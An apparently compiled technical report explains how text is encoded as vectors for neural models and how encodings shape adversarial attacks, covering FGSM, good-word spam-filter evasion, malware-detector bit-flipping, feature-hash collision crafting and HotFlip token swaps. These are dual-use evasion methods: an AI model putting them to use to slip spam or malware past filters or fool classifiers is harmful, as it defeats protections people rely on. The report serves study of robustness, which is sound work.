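# How text is turned into vectors for neural models, and how the encoding shapes adversarial attacks

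## From a string of text to a list of vectors

A neural network computes on numbers. Before it can sort film reviews into positive and negative, or answer a question about a paragraph, a program has to turn the text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The rule for doing this is called an encoding. Most encodings split the text into tokens (characters, parts of words or whole words), look up each token in a fixed, numbered list, and replace it with a vector.

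The encoding affects how well a network learns and how an attacker can make it fail. In the early 2010s, researchers found that a change too small to see can make a network misclassify an image, and they soon had fast methods for finding such changes. These methods adjust every pixel slightly, but text is made of discrete symbols, which can't be adjusted that way. Attacks on text models therefore had to take other forms, and the encoding largely determines which forms are possible.

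### The pipeline

For example, a model might take the review "good film" as input and classify it as positive or not. Its vocabulary, the fixed, numbered list of tokens it can process, has five words.

A program called a tokeniser splits the string at the space into the tokens "good" and "film". (Whole words keep the example simple; many current systems use subword tokenisers, which cut rare words into pieces.) Each token has a number in the vocabulary, here 1 for "good" and 5 for "film". Each number corresponds to a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's number and 0 elsewhere. The last step replaces each one-hot vector with the token's embedding, which is its row in the embedding matrix E. This matrix is a learned table with one row of real numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

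| Number | Token | One-hot vector | Embedding (row of E) | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| 2 | fine | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.1) | 1.1 |
| 3 | great | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1.4, 0.9) | 4.1 |
| 4 | bad | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (1.0, -0.3) | 0.1 |
| 5 | film | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (-1.0, 0.2) | -0.4 |

The model adds up the embeddings and scores the sum by taking its dot product with (1, 3), which means multiplying the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 3, then adding the results. A score above 0 means "positive". For "good film", the sum is (0.0, 0.7) and the score is 2.1. Because the model only adds and multiplies by constants, each word contributes a fixed amount to the score, and the two contributions here, 2.5 and -0.4, also add up to 2.1. These numbers don't come from a real model.

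Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a review classifier from the same parts on a more realistic scale. Their dictionary holds 10,000 words that are frequent in the reviews, plus one special keyword for all other words. It maps each word to an integer key, and an embedding of 128 numbers then replaces the key. The average review has 71 words, so it enters the network as a table of 71 rows and 128 columns. The network is an LSTM, which processes the rows in order and carries a memory from one to the next, so word order can affect its answer, unlike in the toy model, where "film good" and "good film" score the same. The special keyword matters to an attacker because any misspelling that is not in the dictionary gets the same vector as every other unknown word.

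*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), sorts encodings into word counts, one-hot vectors and dense vectors, also called embeddings. Neural models for text mostly use the last two, often one after the other, as here. A program can recover a token from its one-hot vector, and also from its embedding if no two rows of E are equal. The five one-hot vectors lie in a five-dimensional space, while the five embeddings lie in a plane. In both spaces, almost every point corresponds to no token.

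### Lookup as multiplication

Software performs the last step as a lookup: it takes the token number k and copies row k of E. Multiplying the one-hot vector by E gives the same result. Write x for the one-hot vector and e for the embedding, both as columns. Then

e = Eᵀx, or, coordinate by coordinate, eᵢ = Σₖ xₖEₖᵢ.

For "good", the sum is 1 × (1.0, 0.5) plus 0 times each of the other four rows, which leaves (1.0, 0.5). Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, describes the product as "essentially copying" one row. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 128 numbers, the full product would take 1.28 million multiplications per word, all but 128 of them by zero. Programs therefore look up the row directly.

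The multiplication is still worth writing down, because it has a derivative and the lookup has none. There is no token number 1.001, and nobody can ask how the score changes as the number 1 grows slightly. One can ask how it changes as an entry of x grows slightly. Let L be the quantity of interest, either the model's score or its loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), and let g be the gradient of L for the embedding: the list of rates at which L changes as each coordinate of e grows. If xₖ rises by a small amount δ, then eᵢ rises by δEₖᵢ. The chain rule adds up the effects over all coordinates:

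∂L/∂xₖ = Σᵢ Eₖᵢgᵢ, so the gradient for x is Eg.

Entry k of this gradient is the dot product of token k's embedding with g. In the toy model g is (1, 3) for every word, so Eg is (2.5, 1.1, 4.1, 0.1, -0.4), which equals the last column of the table. The match is exact only because the toy model is linear. In a deep network g depends on the whole text, and Eg describes the model's behaviour only very close to the current input.

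Training uses a different gradient, the one for E itself. Rong's derivation shows that only one row of E has a non-zero gradient for each input word, because every entry of x but one is 0. A training step on "good film" therefore changes the rows for "good" and "film" and leaves the other three unchanged. The gradient for the one-hot vector, by contrast, has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that are not in the text. One multiplication thus gives a number for each word that might replace "good", and attacks that choose swaps by gradient start from those numbers.

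### Where the embedding matrix comes from

The numbers in E come from training. One approach is to learn word vectors first, using a simple task and a lot of text, and then reuse the table in other models. Word2vec and GloVe are the best-known methods of this kind.

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) observed in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* that many language systems treated words as indices in a vocabulary, without representing any similarity between them. One-hot vectors have the same defect, since any two of them are equally far apart. The paper introduced word2vec as a replacement, in two variants. The continuous bag-of-words variant predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, and the skip-gram variant predicts the neighbours from the word. The user keeps the word vectors, which are the predictor's parameters, and the predictions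 serve only to train them.

In the skip-gram variant each word w has a vector v(w), and each word c has a second vector u(c) for its role as a neighbour. The model gives the probability of finding c near w as

p(c | w) = exp(u(c)·v(w)) / Σ exp(u(c′)·v(w)),

where the sum runs over every word c′ in the vocabulary. That sum is expensive. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, put its usual length at 100,000 to 10 million terms, and they avoided it with a method called negative sampling. For each real pair of a word and a neighbour, the program draws k random words as false neighbours; 5 to 20 of them worked well on small training sets and 2 to 5 can be enough on large ones. It then adjusts the vectors so that σ(u(c)·v(w)) comes close to 1 for the real pair and close to 0 for the false ones, where σ(z) = 1/(1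 + e⁻ᶻ).

Rong's update rule for the full model explains why words with similar neighbours should end up with similar vectors. After each example, v(w) moves towards the neighbour vectors of words whose probability the model had set too low, and away from those of words whose probability it had set too high. Two words that have the same neighbours are therefore repeatedly pushed in the same directions.

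In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) wrote "We don't really know" why the method produces good representations, and called the usual intuition "very hand-wavy". One of their own remarks takes the intuition further. If the neighbour vectors are fixed and only the word vectors are learned, the problem reduces to logistic regression, which is convex, so any minimum that training finds is the lowest one. Each word then has its own regression, fitted to that word's true and false neighbours. Two words with the same distribution of neighbours therefore have the same solution, as long as it is unique. In real training, both sets of vectors are learned together and the problem is no longer convex, so the argument is a good reason to expect similar vectors rather than a proof.

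GloVe makes the link easier to see. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, began with a table of counts in which X(i, k) is the number of times word k occurs near word i. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, the ratio was 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, it was 0.96. The ratios pick out the words that distinguish ice from steam. To put this information into vectors, GloVe looks for a vector w(i), a neighbour vector u(k) and two constants such that

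w(i)·u(k) + b(i) + c(k) ≈ log X(i, k)

for all pairs that occur, and it minimises the squared error with less weight on rare pairs. Suppose that two words have proportional counts with every neighbour. Then one and the same vector satisfies the equations for both, and the constant b(i) absorbs the difference in frequency.

Words that appear in similar contexts can differ in meaning. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, listed "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in a model first trained to predict words. Both adjectives go with the same nouns, so training a language model can give them similar embeddings, even though a review classifier needs to distinguish them. The toy matrix also places "good" and "bad" close together. They have the same first coordinate and are 0.8 apart, while "film" is about 2 away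 from each.

The other arrangement is to train E together with the model that uses it, which is normal for transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. The rows usually start as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with all the other parameters. Because the training task is again to predict tokens from their surroundings, tokens with similar uses tend to get similar rows here too, though no term in the loss requires it. The two arrangements can also be combined. Miyato and colleagues took their initial embedding matrix from a language model and trained the classifier from there. In a transformer, "film" starts with the same row in every sentence, and later layers adjust that vector according to the neighbouring words. In the rest of this report, "embedding" always means the row.

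### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make the model err, while the correct answer stays the same. That last condition matters for text because changing one word can change the correct answer. Replacing "good" with "bad" in the toy review lowers the score from 2.1 to -0.3 and flips the model's answer. But "bad film" is a negative review, so the model is right and the change is not an adversarial example. This problem is rare in image attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing single pixels does not turn a cat into another animal, whereas deleting one negation can reverse the sentiment of a sentence.

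The change is called the perturbation. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. With only two classes, there is no difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the answers the model returns. Hiding the parameters and gradients gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute on the black-box model's answers, attack the substitute, and use the resulting examples on the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) assumes white-box access partly because earlier work had shown that this method works.

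A limit on the attacker needs a measure of size. Carlini and Wagner describe three that are in wide use, all of them norms of the difference between the changed vector and the original:

- L0 is the number of coordinates that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary length of the difference, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change in any one coordinate.

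A perturbation ball is the set of all vectors within a chosen distance of the original. Which vectors fall inside depends on the norm used to measure distance. The step from the embedding of "good" to that of "fine" is (-0.2, -0.4), which has an L0 of 2, an L2 of about 0.45 and an L∞ of 0.4. The step from "good" to "bad" is (0, -0.8), which has an L0 of 1 and an L2 and L∞ of 0.8. So "bad" is closer to "good" under L0, but "fine" is closer under L2 and L∞. Carlini and Wagner decline to name a best norm even for images, arguing that none perfectly measures human perception of similarity.

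With one-hot vectors, norms can't be used to distinguish a mild word swap from a drastic one. Replacing a word with any other turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so the change has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of √2 and an L∞ norm of 1, whether "good" becomes "fine", "bad" or "film". L0 and L2 can be used to count swaps because they increase with each one, but L∞ is 1 however many words are swapped.

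### The image attack, and what happens to it on text

An image needs no tokeniser. It is already a vector, with one number for the brightness of each pixel, or three for a pixel in colour. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this in the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

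x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL).

The L∞ size of the perturbation is ε, however many pixels there are. In the best-known example, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network labels a photograph "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it. For that picture ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25 of the brightness range, which leaves the digits easy to read. A simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a stronger network misclassified 89.4%.

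Goodfellow and colleagues attribute such large effects to many small changes adding up. Consider a linear model with n inputs whose weights have an average magnitude of m. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so an ε of 0.007 shifts the output by more than 1,000 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. The success of such a crude attack supports this view.

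We can apply the same step to the one-hot vectors of "good film", this time moving against the gradient to lower the score. The signs of Eg are (+, +, +, +, -). With ε at 0.15, the vector for "good" becomes (0.85, -0.15, -0.15, -0.15, 0.15) and the vector for "film" becomes (-0.15, -0.15, -0.15, -0.15, 1.15). Multiplied by E and scored in the usual way, they give -0.36, so the attack works arithmetically. But no string produces these vectors, because a string cannot contain 85 per cent of "good" or minus 15 per cent of "great". Rounding each vector to the nearest one-hot vector gives back "good film" and a score of 2.1.

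No valid input lies between two one-hot vectors. The midpoint between "good" and "fine" is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), and its product with E is (0.9, 0.3), which is not the embedding of any word. A perturbation ball with an L2 radius below √2, or an L∞ radius below 1, contains only the original text. Miyato and colleagues write that the set of one-hot vectors "does not admit infinitesimal perturbation".

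Strictly speaking, pixels are discrete too, since an 8-bit file stores only 256 levels of brightness. But adjacent levels are only 1/255 of the range apart, close enough for the gradient to remain a fair guide, and each pixel can change independently of the rest. The smallest change to a token replaces a whole word, which moves one entry of the one-hot vector from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0. A text also has few places to make a change. The image attack spreads a tiny change over 150,000 numbers, whereas an attacker on "good film" has only two words to work with and must replace at least one of them.

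Perturbing the embeddings instead of the one-hot vectors solves part of the problem, since embeddings consist of real numbers that can change by any amount, but it doesn't solve how to turn the changed embeddings back into text. Papernot and colleagues attribute this difficulty to pre-processing. Image pre-processing is linear and differentiable, so a change to the model's input is easy to carry back to the raw picture, but text pre-processing is neither. Miyato and colleagues, who did perturb embeddings, noted that the perturbed vector maps to no word and that an adversary presumably has no access to the embedding layer. They proposed their method as a way to train better classifiers, not as a defence.

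### Three questions for any encoding

The image attack fails on text for several reasons. A different encoding may remove one and leave the others, so it helps to ask three separate questions about each encoding.

1. What can an attacker change? In the string it is characters, in the one-hot vectors it is the choice of token at each position, and in the embeddings it is every coordinate.
2. How does one measure the change? Papernot and colleagues suggest counting the positions that differ, which suits one-hot vectors. Embeddings allow distances of any size, and then the question is whether a short distance also means a small change for a human reader.
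3. Is the result still text? An altered string always is, if not always a sensible one. An altered one-hot vector is text only if it is another one-hot vector, and an altered embedding only if it coincides with another row of E.

An attacker has the most freedom when changing the embeddings and can use a gradient to guide the changes, but hardly any of the points they can reach correspond to words. Any change to the string still produces text, but there is no gradient with respect to the string. An attacker who can only submit text must end with a string, so changing the vectors is useful only as a way to find one.

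## Word counts: attacks when word order is discarded

The oldest way to encode a text for a classifier is to count its words. The bag-of-words vector has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, and entry xₖ is the number of times word k occurs in the text. This vector is the sum of the one-hot vectors for the text's words, so it does not record their order. The toy model that scored "good film" is a bag-of-words model because its score depends only on the counts.

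Raw counts give a lot of influence to words like "the", which occur in nearly every text and so do little to tell one from another. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies each count by a weight that is larger for rarer words:

tfidfₖ = xₖ · ln(N/nₖ),

where N is the number of documents in the training collection and nₖ is the number that contain word k. Many programs then divide the vector by its L2 norm, so that long and short texts become comparable. Suppose that the collection consists of just two reviews, "good film and good cast" and "bad film".

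| | and | bad | cast | film | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, first review | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Counts, second review | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight ln(N/nₖ) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| TF-IDF, first review | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |
| TF-IDF, second review | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First review, divided by its norm | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Second review, divided by its norm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

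"Film" occurs in both reviews and gets a weight of 0. Common software often adds constants to the formula to avoid this.

### What an attacker can change

Reordering the words in a text doesn't change their counts. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have the same counts, so any model that uses only counts gives both the same answer and gets one of them wrong. An attacker can't change the score by reordering words, but is free to choose whichever order reads best.

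An attacker can still add, delete or replace words. Adding or deleting a word changes one count by 1, and replacing a word changes two counts by 1 each, so no count can change by less than 1. In the toy model, "film" contributes -0.4, so an attacker who is not allowed to change "good" can write "film" six more times. The counts are then 1 for "good" and 7 for "film", the score is 2.5 - 2.8 = -0.3, and the model classifies the review as negative. Many filters record only whether a word is present, as a 1 or a 0, so repeating "film" would not change their scores.

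With TF-IDF, adding a rare word moves the vector further than adding a common one. Adding a word that occurs in only one of 1,000 training documents moves the unnormalised vector by 6.9, while adding one that occurs in half of them moves it by 0.69. A reader sees one extra word either way, so distance between TF-IDF vectors is a poor guide to how visible a change is.

Dividing by the norm makes each entry depend on all the others. If an attacker appends another "and" to the first review, the entry for "and" rises from 0.41 to 0.67, while "good" falls from 0.82 to 0.67 and "cast" from 0.41 to 0.33. The weights don't change, because they come from the training collection. Padding a text with neutral words therefore shrinks the entries for the words that count against the attacker. In a linear model this pulls the word-dependent part of the score towards 0 but can't reverse its sign, so padding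 alone works only if the model's constant term has the sign the attacker wants.

### Spam filters

Attacks on word counts are older than the research on image classifiers. Spammers found early on that they could fool a filter by inserting words typical of ordinary mail, and Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this practice into a formal game between a filter and an attacker. Their filter was naive Bayes, then the standard choice, which scores an email by

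log [P(spam)/P(legitimate)] + Σₖ log [P(xₖ | spam)/P(xₖ | legitimate)].

Each word adds a fixed amount to this sum, as in the toy model. The attacker has to bring the score below the filter's threshold while keeping the total penalty for changes as low as possible. With arbitrary penalties this is as hard as the knapsack problem, but if every added word has the same penalty, the attacker can add the most legitimate-looking words first.

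Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list, and let the attacker make up to 20 changes per email. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam emails. It missed all 481 after the attacker added words, and 408 when the attacker could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. A second filter, which took into account that an email might be a disguised version of a more obvious spam email, missed 93 under the first attack and 164 under the second. However, this filter was designed using the attacker's exact strategy, and the attacker knew every parameter of the original filter.

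Later work dropped the second assumption. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained naive Bayes and logistic regression filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. They used the filters' weights to estimate how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the attacker chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression | Average test emails sent |
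|---|---|---|---|
| Most common words on Usenet | 898 | 845 | 0 |
| Words far more common in ordinary English than in spam (best source for each filter) | 112 | 149 | 0 |
| First helpful words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Most helpful words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Adding random dictionary words to spam made it easier to catch, probably because so much spam already contained them. Logistic regression was the more accurate filter, but it was also easier to beat by testing words against it, because it puts large weights on some words.

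In these tests, the attacker starts with one email that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on either side of the threshold. The attacker then adds each dictionary word in turn to the blocked version and notes which words make the filter accept it. Because a word's contribution is fixed, regardless of its position or neighbours, a word that helps this email will help any other email that doesn't yet contain it.

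Retraining was the only effective remedy that Lowd and Meek found. When they added up to 100 good words to each spam email, the original filters blocked between 63% and almost 100% less spam than before. After retraining on such emails, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. Retraining helps only while spammers keep using the same words, and Lowd and Meek only assume ("and hope") that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new ones.

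*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examines whether whole-word steps make the attacker's job harder when a linear filter returns only a verdict. If features could take any value, an attacker could estimate each weight by moving one feature until the verdict flips. The attack with the lowest total penalty for changes would then alter only the feature with the most weight relative to its penalty. When features can only be 0 or 1, even determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

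The attacker doesn't need to know that much. The paper's algorithm starts from a legitimate email and undoes its differences from the spam one by one, keeping a difference only if the filter would block the email without it. It also replaces two differences with one wherever the result still gets through. If every change counts equally, the algorithm provably ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes. On the Hotmail filters, it needed a median of 23 changed words against naive Bayes and 10 against logistic regression, typically within 17% of the minimum. These figures exclude runs in which the search never got started, which were 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for logistic regression. The search used a median of 261,000 test emails against naive Bayes and 119,000 against logistic regression, so whole-word steps make the attack more work but don't protect the filter much.

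### Following a gradient to a vector of zeros and ones

In a neural network that takes word counts as input, a word's contribution to the output isn't fixed, but a white-box attacker can compute the gradient for each count and use it to decide which counts to change. As with one-hot vectors, a gradient step produces fractions. Much of the work on converting these fractions back to whole numbers comes from malware detection, where each entry in the input vector is 1 if a program contains a certain feature, such as a call to a particular system function, and 0 if it doesn't. Such a vector has the same form as one that records which words occur in an email.

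Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, adapted the fast gradient sign method in several ways. Two versions take many small steps, keep every entry between 0 and 1, and round at the end:

- Deterministic rounding turns every entry above a threshold, usually 0.5, into 1 and the rest into 0.
- Randomised rounding draws a separate threshold for each entry, so that 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%.

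The other versions never leave the zeros and ones. At each step they ask how much the loss would rise if an entry flipped, which to a first approximation is ∂L/∂xₖ for an entry of 0 and -∂L/∂xₖ for an entry of 1. Bit coordinate ascent flips the single entry with the largest estimated gain. Bit gradient ascent flips every entry whose gain is at least ‖∇L‖₂/√m, where m is the number of entries; this is the root mean square of the gradient's coordinates. Both keep the visited vector with the highest loss. (Attacks on one-hot sequences use the same kind of estimate, but must also choose a position.)

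The experiment used Windows programs with 22,761 possible system calls. The attacker could add calls but not remove any, since removal might break the malware. With no attack, 8.1% of the malware got past an ordinary network. The two rounding methods and bit gradient ascent each raised this to 99.7%, while bit coordinate ascent raised it to 41.7%. Bit coordinate ascent flips one entry in each of its 50 steps, so it can add at most 50 calls, while the other methods have no such limit.

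These results suggest that the rounding rule hardly matters, and *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) reached the same conclusion on another dataset. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, found that the rule does matter for an attack that minimizes the L2 size of the change. Against an undefended network, the attack's success rate stayed at 100% with their own rounding rule but was 49% with the better of the two older rules.

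The difference probably comes from the fractions that an attack leaves. Al-Dujaili and colleagues took 50 steps of 0.02, chosen so that an entry could move all the way from 0 to 1. An attack that minimises L2 instead spreads small changes over many entries. Suppose that an email's spam score must fall by 1, and that adding any one of ten absent words would lower it by 0.5. The smallest L2 change adds 0.2 of each word. Deterministic rounding returns all ten entries to 0, so the attack fails. Randomised rounding adds two words on average and succeeds about 62% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's prioritised rounding sorts the entries by the size of their change, sets them to their new whole values one by one, and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input. Here it adds two words and succeeds. A test with a weak rounding rule can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

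### From a count vector back to a document

After rounding, the vector is valid. Any list of non-negative whole numbers, not all zero, is the count vector of some string, because the words can be written out in any order. But the string may not be one that a person would write, since words are chosen by gradient for their effect on the loss, without regard to grammar. For example, "good" followed by seven copies of "film" has a valid count vector.

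The attacker can often repair this by hand. Since the model ignores order, the attacker can arrange the added words into sentences, and Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer could search the internet for paragraphs rich in good words. The other words in those paragraphs also affect the model's output. The attacker has less freedom if the encoding also counts pairs of neighbouring words. A vector can then contain a 1 for the pair "good film" and a 0 for "good", which no string produces, and even a set of pairs that looks consistent may not fit together into one text.

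### Feature hashing

A fixed vocabulary also lets misspelled words evade a filter. Spammers wrote "vi@gra" because a filter that had learned a weight for the correct spelling had none for the misspelling. Feature hashing replaces the stored vocabulary with a hash function h, which turns any string into a large, random-looking but repeatable number. The program adds 1 to entry h(word) mod M of the vector, where M is the vector's chosen length. Every misspelling then has an entry, and the filter can learn a weight for it from later examples, although a new misspelling usually maps to an entry unrelated to the original word.

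There are more possible strings than entries, so some words must share an index. If "great" and "bad" have the same index, "great film" and "bad film" become the same vector, and no training can separate them. Collisions are rare among common words if M is large. For example, 10,000 words spread over about a million entries produce roughly 48 colliding pairs. Some versions use a second hash function to decide whether a word adds or subtracts 1, so that the errors from collisions tend to cancel. Two words with the same index are then identical to the model only if they also have the same sign.

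These collisions are accidental, unlike those in defences that merge words on purpose. An attacker who knows h can search for useful ones without sending the filter any emails. To imitate a particular good word, the attacker hashes made-up strings until one has the same index as that word. This takes M attempts on average, or 2M if the sign must match too, which is a small computation for a million entries. The string means nothing to a reader, but the filter gives it the full weight of the good word.

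## Choosing a token swap from the gradient of the one-hot vector

An attacker of a bag-of-words model only chooses which counts to change. Most neural models take an ordered sequence of tokens, so the attacker must also choose a position. The average review in Papernot and colleagues' dataset has 71 words and their dictionary has 10,000, which allows 71 × 9,999 = 709,929 ways to replace a single word. An attacker could run the model on every one of them and keep the best. The gradient for the one-hot vectors gives an approximate answer with much less computation.

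### The estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, treated a swap as a step from one one-hot vector to another. To replace token a at position i with token b, the attacker subtracts 1 from entry a of the vector at that position and adds 1 to entry b. Call this step v. It has a -1 at a, a +1 at b and 0 everywhere else in the sequence. To a first approximation, the loss L changes by the dot product of the step with the gradient:

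L(x + v) - L(x) ≈ ∇ₓL · v = ∂L/∂x(i, b) - ∂L/∂x(i, a),

where x(i, b) is entry b of the one-hot vector at position i. The estimated rise in loss is therefore the gradient at b minus the gradient at a. One forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, provide every number the attacker needs. Estimating all 709,929 swaps then takes only subtractions. And because x + v is again a sequence of one-hot vectors, the result is always a text.

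The estimated rise can also be written in terms of embeddings. The one-hot gradient is Eg, where E is the embedding matrix and g is the gradient for the embedding at that position, so the estimate equals (e_b - e_a)·g, where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement. Recent work often starts from this version. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose the position and the new token together, and *CamoDocs* (2026) uses it to rank the candidates at one position. The attacker has to subtract e_a·g when comparing positions, but at a single position it is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can just look for the largest e_b·g.

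By the chain rule, one-hot gradients and embedding gradients give the same score for a token swap. *GlitchMiner* (2024) distinguishes methods that use one from methods that use the other, as if the choice affected accuracy, but these methods differ in how many of the top candidates they then test with the real model.

### The estimate on "good film"

The toy model converts its score s into a probability of "positive", 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The log loss for a positive review is minus the logarithm of that probability, or ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). "Good film" has a score of 2.1, a probability of 0.89 and a loss of 0.116. At that score, the loss changes by -0.109 per unit of score. Multiplying each word's contribution to the score by -0.109 gives the gradient for the one-hot vector at either position: -0.273 for "good", -0.120 for "fine", -0.447 for "great", -0.011 for "bad" and 0.044 for "film". Replacing "good"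 with "fine" should therefore raise the loss by -0.120 - (-0.273) = 0.153.

| Replacement for "good" | Length of the step between embeddings | Estimated rise in loss | True rise in loss | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.57 | -0.175 | -0.091 | 3.7 |
| fine | 0.45 | 0.153 | 0.288 | 0.7 |
| bad | 0.80 | 0.262 | 0.739 | -0.3 |
| film | 2.02 | 0.316 | 1.056 | -0.8 |

(Every replacement for "film" lowers the loss, so none of them is of use to the attacker.)

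The estimates are guaranteed to be in the right order because the score is linear in the one-hot vectors and the log loss always rises when the score falls. But their sizes are wrong. The estimate is about half the true rise for "fine" and less than a third for "film". The loss curve gets steeper as the score falls, while the estimate keeps using the slope at a score of 2.1.

None of these swaps produces an adversarial example. "Film film" isn't a review, and "bad film" really is negative. "Fine film" roughly keeps the meaning, but its score is still above 0. A word of opposite meaning is among those that raise the loss most, so attackers who swap whole words have to restrict the replacements allowed for each word.

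### Insertions, deletions and several changes in a row

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the method mainly for models that read characters, where changing one token usually leaves the word recognisable. An attacker may also want to insert or delete a character, and they treat either edit as a series of swaps. Each word occupies a fixed number of slots, with padding after its last letter. Inserting "r" after the "f" of "film" gives "frilm", so the second slot changes from "i" to "r", the third from "l" to "i", the fourth from "m" to "l" and the fifth from padding to "m". The estimate for the insertion is the sum of the estimates for these four swaps. Deleting the "i" from "film" gives "flm", which takes three swaps because "l" and "m" each move one slot to the left and padding fills the fourth slot.

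The vector for a chain of N swaps has N entries of -1 and N entries of +1, so its L2 norm is √(2N). The method divides each estimate by this norm so that an insertion near the start of a long word doesn't score higher than a single swap just because its sum has more terms. The estimate is probably rougher for chains than for single swaps, since it treats a shifted letter as an unrelated new letter, while a network that detects groups of letters may still detect the group one slot further along.

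To make several changes, the attacker applies one, computes a new gradient on the changed text, and chooses again. The new gradient is necessary because changes interact. In "not good", replacing "not" with "very" makes the phrase positive, and so does replacing "good" with "bad". Making both replacements gives "very bad", which is negative, and the attacker could not tell this from the gradient on the original phrase.

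A greedy search keeps only the best change at each step. Beam search keeps the b best sequences of changes found so far, extends each of them, and again keeps the best b. Ebrahimi and colleagues score a sequence by adding up the estimates along it, each computed on the text as it stood just before that change:

score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = ∂L(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂L(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂L(x₂)/∂c₃,

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ is the text after change c₁, and x₂ is the text after c₁ and c₂. With r steps, the search takes about br forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every swap at every step would take about brn|V| forward passes for a text of n characters and an alphabet of |V|. Take a news story of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and 20 steps. The gradient search needs about 200 passes in each direction, and the exhaustive one about 2.8 million forward passes.

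### The attack on news stories

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on AG's News, which contains short news texts in four equal-sized classes: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. They trained the model on 120,000 texts and used a tenth of the 7,600 test texts for the attack. The model represents each character by an embedding of 25 numbers. It combines the characters of a word into one vector with a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the word, and then feeds the word vectors to a two-layer LSTM.

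The attacker used beam search with a width of 10 and could change up to 10% of a text's characters. A change was allowed only if the resulting string was not in the vocabulary, which stopped the attack from turning one real word into another. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of the texts even when the model had to predict the wrong class with a confidence of at least 0.9. When a confidence of 0.5 was enough, the attacker changed 4.18% of the characters on average. About 80% of the changes were swaps, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. Greedy search did worse than beam search, particularly at the higher confidence threshold. An attacker who tried random character changes without access to the gradient did much worse than either.

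In one story about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the model's label from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95%. The model's confidence was low to begin with, which made the label easier to change, but the size of the jump is still striking. The word vectors that the network builds from characters partly explain it. After one swap turned "local" into "loral", the word vector nearest to that of "loral" was that of "moral".

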